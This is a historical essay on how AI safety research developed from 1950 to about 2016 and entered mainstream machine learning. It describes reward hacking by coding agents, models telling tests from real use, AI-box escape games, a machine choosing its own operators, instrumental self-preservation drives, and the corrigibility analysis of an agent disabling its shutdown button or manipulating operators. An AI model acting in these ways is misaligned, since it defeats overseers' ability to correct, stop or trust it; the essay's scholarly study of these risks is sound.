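# How AI safety research grew and became part of mainstream AI development

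## What AI safety research is, and what becoming mainstream would mean

AI safety research is work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It began with scattered warnings from computing pioneers in the mid-twentieth century, and for some years after 2000 a few small institutes did most of it. Since about 2015 it has spread into machine-learning conferences, the companies that build AI, and governments. Outsiders also studied crash protection before it became a normal part of car design. Has safety become an ordinary part of building AI in the same way, or is it still the work of a separate group whose results the builders can use or ignore? Absorption here means that a concern first pursued by a separate group becomes routine in a technology's own research and production.

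Safety research does not become part of mainstream AI development automatically. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the record of a US National Science Foundation meeting, says that designers of learning algorithms have traditionally put accuracy first. It recommends making safety a "first-class design objective", which implies that safety was not one already. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that the two kinds of work also need different kinds of proof. Ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, so a good demonstration is enough, but safety research has to show what nobody can make the system do. The 0.1% of cases that a system fails on a standard test are therefore more informative for safety research than its 99.9% score.

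### The basic terms

Machine learning means building software by adjusting it to data or feedback instead of writing its rules by hand. A language model is a machine-learning system that learns to predict text. Today's AI assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) run on language models. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has long worried about extinction from AI, gives the example of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 did not follow instructions, but if a user typed "Strawberry -> Fraise", then "Orange -> Orange", then "Apple ->", it would continue with "Pomme". It could translate, but only when a translation was the most likely continuation of the text.

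Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. GPT-3 had the ability but lacked the alignment. In a more recent case, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. Agents from all the leading developers did about as well as possible on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. The paper treats that gap as a measure of reward hacking, which is satisfying the measure of success while missing its purpose. Some of the gap may be inability, since combining features is harder than building them one by one, and the smaller models had larger gaps. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a system that fails to do what its user wants is misaligned or incapable.

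AI ethics is research on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Its best-known findings come from systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and face-analysis software whose error rates differed between groups of people. The field has its own venues, most notably the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Its researchers look for the source of harm in how people build and use a system as well as in the model.

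Safety engineering, the discipline of preventing accidents in aircraft, power plants, vehicles and other technical systems, is much older than either. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. One of the paper's examples is a cockpit display so dense with information that it overloads the pilot, whose attention lapses and whose reactions slow. Nobody in the field expects zero risk. Each industry decides how much risk it will accept, and standards such as ISO 26262 for cars turn the definition into procedures that companies follow.

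AI safety overlaps with all of these, and people define its scope differently, with philosophers still disputing what it should include. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts the term to unintended harm and leaves deliberate attacks to security. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes malicious misuse as well as malfunction. The report's 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks that arise with the most capable systems.

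AI existential safety covers the most severe risks, in which AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use self-driving cars as an example of a safety problem that is not existential, since a car can kill someone but cannot end the species. A solution might still carry over to more powerful systems, or it might fail to carry over and leave people with a false sense of security. They argue that unfair treatment by an algorithm is usually not a safety problem at all, though it could become an existential one if AI systems gained enough influence over how societies run.

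### How the label shifted

Krueger has also written a short history of the name, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He calls himself a long-time member of the existential safety community, and he was a founding research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute. He writes that the term "AI safety" caught on around 2015, in what he views as an effort to legitimise concern about extinction by broadening it. The term also came to cover keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set out practical research problems, including reward hacking.

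*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) corroborates part of this, giving the same sequence of philosophers' fears about superintelligence followed by the technical agenda of *Concrete Problems*. The only evidence for the motive is Krueger's impression of what other people were trying to do. Krueger's date also needs a qualification, because Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had already put "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in the title of a 2011 conference paper. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025) credits Yampolskiy with coining the term. Both accounts can be right, because Krueger dates the term's adoption and doesn't say who coined it.

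Once the term "AI safety" was broad, people needed ways to divide it. Krueger remembers a split between "short-term" and "long-term" safety, with AI ethics lumped in with car-crash problems as short-term. *AI and safety*, a 2018 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes a passage that uses the same terms. It puts model bias under short-term safety and superintelligence under long-term, with a middle category between them. Krueger disliked the short-term/long-term split because it assumed that any threat of extinction was far away.

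Those who cared mainly about extinction then looked for narrower terms. One was "alignment", which Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis described as having overtaken "AI safety" in popularity and as more specific to existential risk. The word was in use by 2014, the date Critch and Krueger give for a research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The other term was "existential safety". By Krueger's account, people popularised it to fight the dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier. He co-wrote a 2020 report with the phrase in its title.

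The meaning of "alignment" soon broadened. Techniques for making language models follow instructions turned GPT-3 into a product that people could use without special skill, and AI researchers began to use the word for getting these models to do what one wants. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. He sees a danger in the mainstream usage because a company may call a model aligned when it seems so to the staff, while what he calls the assurance problem (how anyone could tell whether the model is trustworthy) remains unsolved. He also distinguishes a tool that does what its user intends from an agent whose values are good enough that one could hand it control, and success with the first doesn't prove success with the second.

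In the latest change of name, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025). A ministerial statement of the same day said the new name better described what the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

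The earlier record does not support this. When the institute opened in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent. Fearnley and Habli quote a 2024 government document that includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the safety-relevant properties of a system. So the stated remit did narrow on the ethics side, whatever the staff had been working on. In his letter, Kyle still warns that risks may come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them, which is a long-standing concern of the existential safety community.

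The United States, by contrast, dropped "safety" from its institute's name without replacing it with "security". In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Testing remained part of its work. NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses the centre, describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. Krueger attributes the move towards "AI security" to politics, and says that the Trump administration and technology interests had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" to dismiss it.

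Fearnley and Habli reverse Krueger's history, starting from safety engineering and finding that injustice, extinction and milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing, were added later. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Krueger follows a community that wanted a respectable name, while Fearnley and Habli follow a word with a settled engineering meaning that this community and others then broadened. Mainstream AI can adopt "safety" in one sense without adopting it in another, so a company that takes up reliability testing may still do no research on extinction.

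### Five signs of absorption

People use the label "AI safety" so inconsistently that it is better to look at the work they do. Five signs would show that safety had become part of ordinary AI development.

1. Safety papers appear in general conferences. The ones that matter most are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where much of machine learning's leading work comes out after peer review. Papers that circulate only at safety researchers' own workshops and on their own forums do not count.
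2. Ordinary developers use safety methods. An engineer with no special interest in safety applies a technique that came out of safety research, because that is how one builds the product.
3. Products must pass safety tests. The weight is on "must": a company that runs a test, publishes the score and releases the model whatever the score was has not met this condition.
4. Safety staff can change or stop a release. They need the authority to do it against the wishes of colleagues who have a launch date to meet.
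5. Outside bodies check the results. These are people whom the developer cannot overrule, with enough access to find out if its claims are wrong.

The later signs generally require a developer to give up more than the earlier ones. A company can publish a conference paper without delaying a product, but it can lose its lead over competitors if it stops a release. One sign can therefore be strong while another is missing, and we can't tell from a rise in the number of papers alone who can halt a launch. It is also easy to read too much into the second sign, because alignment techniques made GPT-3 saleable, which gave companies a commercial reason to adopt them even if they cared nothing for safety.

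At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Several had added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In those cases testing changed a product, which partly meets the third sign and perhaps the fourth. But most such measures were voluntary, and companies can relax rules they set for themselves. Only a few jurisdictions had started to write the measures into law. The tests were also becoming less reliable, because models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

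### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all five signs. Documents record what an organisation said and when, but not necessarily what it did. In the British renaming, the official statement that priorities never changed is good evidence of what ministers wanted people to believe but weak evidence of what the staff did. Counts of papers or people can measure growth, but they depend on the definitions chosen. Silva and Oduro, who used a language model to sort tens of thousands of conference papers, call the definitions they supplied their main design decision. Their scheme puts work on making a narrow medical classifier more robust under "reliability", and a wider definition of safety would include it and raise the total. Surveys record opinions, and their results depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. A researcher may say in a survey that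 AI risk deserves more attention and never work on it. Ethnographers, who spend time among the people they study, can observe what a questionnaire misses, such as whether anyone listens when a safety team objects, but they cover only a few places at a time and depend on who lets them in. Historical comparison can identify the steps by which another industry made safety routine. A commentary in Tech Policy Press goes further and recommends borrowing directly from aircraft certification and the monitoring of medicines. But historical comparison cannot establish that AI will follow the same course. Fearnley and Habli caution that nuclear engineers developed their safety rules for largely closed plants with well-understood ways of failing, whereas a general-purpose AI model is opaque, changes with each update and is used in almost every sector at once.

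## Early warnings and the first institutes, 1950 to 2013

The first people to warn about AI were mathematicians and engineers who did so in passing, and none of them started a research programme. Institutes devoted to the subject opened only from 2000 onwards, and most AI researchers ignored them or thought they were wrong.

### Turing and Wiener

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether one could pass for a person in typed conversation. The paper isn't about safety, but it answers the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing called this the "Heads in the Sand" objection and attributed it to a fear of losing humanity's "commanding position". He thought it too weak to need refuting, and joked that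 people might instead seek consolation in the transmigration of souls. Rejecting the objection doesn't show that the fear is unfounded, since the dreadfulness of an outcome is no evidence that it won't happen.

Turing discussed the danger directly in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that humans as a species should still feel greatly humbled. In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think, and to take control at some stage. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as expecting it within a thousand years if it came at all.

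The May talk was part of a series by five British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, compares how three of them responded to a remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Douglas Hartree agreed with her, and Max Newman had reservations. Turing rejected the usual reading. He said that a machine does only what we order, but that we need not know what the orders will lead to. The only review Jones could find, in the BBC's weekly magazine, was by a listener who said the idea of thinking machines did not frighten him but disliked it because it seemed to him a misuse of words.

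Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), turned Turing's point about unforeseen consequences into an argument about control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) starts with programs that played checkers. The simplest gave fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then picked the move with the highest total. A learning program also stopped from time to time to review the record of past games and change the weights to those that best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Wiener concluded that they had escaped their makers' fully effective control. This was a strong claim, because the programmers still chose which factors the program could weigh, but he based it on machines that existed.

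His worry was partly about speed. People may be able to understand any machine they build, he wrote, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task. By then, being able to stop the machine would be of little use. He compared the human supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because they send back no information about where the body is.

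Wiener also worried that machines would be given the wrong purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine for fighting a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even though the nation was destroyed. Researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking, and Wiener described it when AI consisted largely of board games. He wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better make certain beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he attributed the danger to "intellectual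 laziness" in people who did not grasp what machines could and could not do.

Little research followed. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Jonah Sinick pointed out in 2013 how closely the paper matched the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, by then a leading figure in AI safety. The 53-year gap suggests that no continuous literature connected the paper to later work.

### Good's intelligence explosion

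I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, asked what would happen once machines became good at designing machines. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an early version of his answer. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for the date of all this was 1978.

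*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the most quoted version of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is a few sentences long and has four steps, each of which is open to dispute.

Good began with the possibility of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, because a brain with too many neurons might run into organisational problems it could not overcome, just as firms and countries can grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but he gave no proof.

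Good next argues that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. This follows from his definition, and a critic has to attack the definition. Real machines surpass people at some tasks long before others, and one that was the best translator but a poor engineer would not start an intelligence explosion. But Good's definition is stricter than his argument needs, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough.

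Then comes the explosion. The machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one again, and human intelligence is "left far behind". Good says that this would "unquestionably" happen, and here the argument is at its weakest. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that many people have questioned it, and treats the matter as one of returns on reinvestment: how much extra intelligence does a machine get from spending its intelligence on improving itself? Suppose that each generation is 50% more capable than the last. After ten generations the machines are about 58 times as capable as the first. But suppose that the first redesign adds 50% of the original capability, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on, because the easy improvements go first. Then the machines go on improving forever and never become twice as capable as the first. Both series fit the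 premise that each machine can design a better one. Good's words don't tell us which is right, and nor do they tell us how long a generation takes, which depends on building and testing as well as thinking. An associate editor of the 1962 volume added a further doubt, that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. (The example was psychical research.)

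The conclusion is that people will not have to invent anything more after the first ultraintelligent machine, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this proviso, as Yudkowsky does when he quotes the passage. But the proviso is a serious difficulty, because people would depend for their safety on advice from the machine they were trying to control, and they could trust that advice only if the machine were already safe.

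Good returned to this in 1970, writing that switching off the power was not a simple remedy because the machine could recommend who its operators should be. It might have them well paid, choose older men who would not mind losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. He asked for an association to study the question and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, included the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas published under his screen name, lukeprog (2012).

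I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, connects this claim with the nuclear arms race and with Good's memory of how computing machines had helped to defeat Germany. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. That prediction was wrong, which suggests that he misjudged how hard the machine would be to build, but it is not evidence against his argument about what would happen afterwards. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In an autobiographical note of 1998, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening line should now read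 "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

### Two papers from the 1990s

Good's idea reached a wider public through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) took the word "singularity" from a conversation of John von Neumann's about technical progress becoming so fast that human affairs could not continue as we know them, and tied it to the creation of intellects greater than ours. Vinge also argued that nobody could keep such an intellect confined. He compared it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes up about half a minute of theirs. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to freedom. He named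 the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome if people could neither prevent the singularity nor confine it. His argument assumes that the machine would be that fast and would have a reason to get out.

The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington took a more practical approach in 1994. They were building "softbots", programs that carried out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer system. A softbot asked to free up disk space might delete files that the user could not replace. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, a paper at the main conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), they borrowed Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being, and asked how to define "harm" precisely enough for a program to avoid it. Their method let users list conditions that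 the softbot must not disturb, and others that it could disturb only if it restored them before finishing. The softbot's planner then looked for a way to reach the goal within those limits. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

The 1994 paper treats harm avoidance as part of designing an ordinary program, and its argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, which it never mentions. It also appeared where other AI researchers would see it, which makes it an early case of safety work inside the mainstream. It had a few successors but did not change how people built software agents. Its method works only for harms that somebody has thought to list, so it did not solve Wiener's problem of saying what we really want.

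### The first institutes

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated purpose, according to tax forms quoted by Timelines Wiki, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant to set off the intelligence explosion themselves and make it go well, which was not the aim Good had in mind when he asked for an association thirty years earlier.

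*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) says that the institute later turned from creating or hastening advanced AI to dealing with its dangers, but that it is unclear when. The purpose stated on the institute's tax forms first changed in 2007, but Yudkowsky's own views had probably shifted earlier, since he has called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. By 2010 the institute described its job as working out how to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion "good rather than bad" (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around the start of 2013.

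In his early work, Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. His 2001 design gave the system the main goal of becoming friendlier, with an idea of friendliness that experience could correct. In 2004 he proposed whose values the system should serve, under the name coherent extrapolated volition. The system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden et al. point out that this leaves open how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a design philosophy, not something a programmer could implement.

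Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's point about confinement. In his "AI box experiments", he played a captive AI in a typed conversation with a volunteer gatekeeper who could let it out. Timelines Wiki lists two games in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI each time. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. Three games show at most that some people who expect to keep the AI confined can be talked into releasing it.

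The institute worked outside the universities. Timelines Wiki names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as the main funders of these early organisations, and describes close ties to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the second institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, at the University of Oxford in 2005. It studied threats to human existence in general, including advanced AI, and gave the subject a place in academic philosophy but not in computer science.

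### Goals, drives and the shutdown button

Bostrom had already published the best-known thought experiment in the field. In a 2003 paper, he imagined a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Limiting the number of paperclips doesn't obviously help. If the goal is to make exactly one million, the system can never be certain that it has counted correctly. It can always become slightly more certain by counting again, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

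The example rests on two general claims. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would develop the same "drives", because certain things are useful for almost any goal. A system can't make paperclips or cure cancer if it no longer exists, so either goal gives it a reason to protect itself. The other drives on his list are acquiring resources, improving itself, behaving rationally and resisting changes to its goal. Bostrom later developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. His orthogonality thesis, from 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, where intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. Together the claims imply that we can't rely on a system to abandon a bad goal as it becomes very capable, and that even a trivial goal could bring it into conflict with people.

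The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that the systems people actually build will have bad goals, as critics pointed out. Yudkowsky had described an AI that learns to treat smiling faces as a sign of human happiness and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied that this machine would have to be clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, thinks that most lay people would agree with Hibbard. Yudkowsky's side answers that the machine may understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still not act on it, because understanding a wish doesn't make it a goal. That is a fair answer if the goal is fixed early and separately from the machine's knowledge. Whether it is depends on how people build the machine, and in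 these years nobody knew how they would.

The most careful work in this tradition was *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at MIRI. It asked how to design a system that would let its operators switch it off. Suppose that a system chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Its plan is worth 10 if it runs to the end, but there is a 20% chance that the operators will press its shutdown button first. If the system doesn't interfere with the button, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 plus 0.2 times the value it places on being shut down, which the designers choose.

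| Value of shutdown | Leaves the button alone | Disables the button | Gets itself switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 10 | 12 |

If shutdown is worth 0, disabling the button raises the expected value from 8 to 10, so the system disables it. It does not need to hate people or fear death to do this. If shutdown is worth 12, the system does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by alarming the operators. Setting the two values equal removes any gain from resisting or seeking shutdown, but the system also gains nothing by keeping the button working. If the wire breaks and repairing it would lower the expected value by 0.1, the system does better by leaving it broken.

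Burden et al. point out that in the equal case the system may also take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. Suppose it can choose between a safe plan worth 10 and a gamble with an even chance of 20 or 0. Both average 10. But if the system can get itself switched off for a value of 10 when the gamble fails, the gamble's average rises to 15, which makes it better than the safe plan. Soares and colleagues examined subtler ways of adjusting the values and found none that met all their requirements, which included not deceiving the operators and not building new systems that lacked the button.

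All this assumes a system that maximises expected value. Burden et al. observe that people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, do not obviously behave like that, so human-level intelligence doesn't require it. Criticism also came from within the Future of Humanity Institute, where Drexler (2019) objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence had adopted an idealised model of human decision makers, and proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. The shutdown result is sound for the kind of agent it describes, but in 2013 nobody knew whether anyone would build one, and the theorists had no system on which to test their claims.

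### How established scientists responded

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, was an early sceptic, although he took catastrophe seriously enough to write *Our Final Century* (2003), a book about the ways civilisation might end. Burden et al. quote his description of Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity in 2045, as at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Rees compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Burden et al., who are themselves worried about AI, call his scepticism perfectly reasonable because the claims then had neither a formal framework nor observations behind them. Rees later helped found a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risks, including AI.

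AI researchers gave their own answer through the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, set up in 2008. Bart Selman of Cornell University was co-chair. About two dozen people served on the panel, including such prominent figures in AI as Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. Etzioni was also a member, as was Milind Tambe, who had co-written a reply to the 1994 call to arms. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute was listed as a member. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

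In its interim report of August 2009, the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It recommended telling the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were and why scientists were not alarmed. But members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. The panel also studied nearer-term problems, such as criminal uses of AI and legal responsibility for what autonomous systems do.

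The report is good evidence of what leading researchers thought, but it gives much less reason to believe they were right. It is only a few pages long and offers no argument for its scepticism that could be checked against Good's premises. It also, oddly, recommends reassuring the public while recommending work to find out how likely the danger was. Still, the panel accepted a part of the problem that AI researchers could recognise as their own, which was verifying what a complicated program will do, and set aside the story about superintelligence that had led others to the same question. Weld and Etzioni had done much the same in 1994.

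The panel created no research programme or funding to go with its advice. However, less than six years after the Asilomar meeting, Soares and colleagues published their paper on the shutdown button at a workshop of AAAI's own annual conference.

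## How safety questions entered machine learning, 2014 to 2021

In 2014 Nick Bostrom gathered the theorists' arguments into a book, *Superintelligence*, which received praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and much press coverage. Burden et al. summarize the case for alarm at the time in three steps: first, progress in AI makes a sudden leap and produces a goal-directed system that can dominate the rest of the world; second, nearly every goal such a system might have leads to catastrophe, because more resources would help it achieve that goal; and third, anyone who builds such a system without great care will therefore cause the catastrophe.

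The second step counts possible goals, and Ben Garfinkel later objected that counting is a poor way to predict what engineers will build. A plane with ten windows has 1,024 possible arrangements of open and shut windows, and all but one have a window open, yet planes fly with their windows shut because people make sure of it. The objection works only if designers can tell what goals a system has, and Burden et al. point out that a deceptive system might hide its aims until it was powerful. The dispute depends on how people train AI systems, which machine-learning researchers knew more about than philosophers did.

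Few of them wanted to discuss it. David Krueger, who was entering the field at the time, recalled in a memoir about a decade later that researchers often dismissed the book as philosophy. That was harder to do with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who had been raising the same worry in public since 2013. By Krueger's account, people around Krueger dismissed Russell too, as a member of the old school that preceded machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose long-neglected work on neural networks had just begun to produce results, played down the danger. Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Krueger's memories are those of someone who thinks his colleagues were wrong, and they don't show how many researchers held each view.

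### The open letter and the first grants

In January 2015 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, calling for research on how to keep AI safe. It came out of a meeting in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, where the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit in Boston, had brought AI researchers together with people from the older safety institutes. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre that Martin Rees helped to found, reported over 70 signatures on 11 January. The total later passed 8,000. Other signatories include both chairs of the sceptical 2009 panel, the three founders of DeepMind, Weld and Etzioni from the 1994 call to arms, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

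People who disagreed about much else could sign the letter because it asked for little. It recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", so Hinton's signature is not evidence that he had come to share Bostrom's view.

The disputed ideas were in a longer document that accompanied the letter and shared its title (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The document divides the technical work on robust AI into four questions.

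- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
- Control: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

Verification can prove only that a system will meet certain requirements if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Those assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designer should have asked for a clean floor, can follow its instructions perfectly by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

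The second half of the document applies the same four headings to machines that might surpass people. Under "control", the near-term part covers how a self-driving car returns control to its driver, and the long-term part covers MIRI's shutdown problem. An engineer who accepted the first as a proper research topic could see the second as a harder version of it. Russell and his co-authors defended the long-term part by comparing it to home insurance, where a modest premium is worth paying even if the chance of a fire is not high, as long as it is non-negligible. They added that Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison is a good reason not to ignore the risk, but an insurer pays out after a fire, while nobody knew whether this research would help.

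On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million for such research, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won a share of about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supplied $1,186,000 of it. One grant went to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, for work on superintelligence. Others went to Thomas Dietterich, for learning systems that notice when they are failing in a new situation, and to Manuela Veloso, for systems that explain their decisions to people. Dietterich and Veloso had both served on the 2009 panel, which had found no money for the research it recommended. Musk, who was alarmed by superintelligence, was now funding some of that research.

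Musk also helped set up OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in December 2015. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counts it among the groups that AI researchers founded in these years to understand and shape the effects of their work.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

The letter had shown that researchers would endorse safety in general terms, but it was too general to suggest experiments that a doctoral student could run. In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed such experiments in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper deals with accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorts them by where the designer went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but have no practical way to check it often.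 The system may also learn badly even when the objective is right. The paper derives five problems from these categories and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

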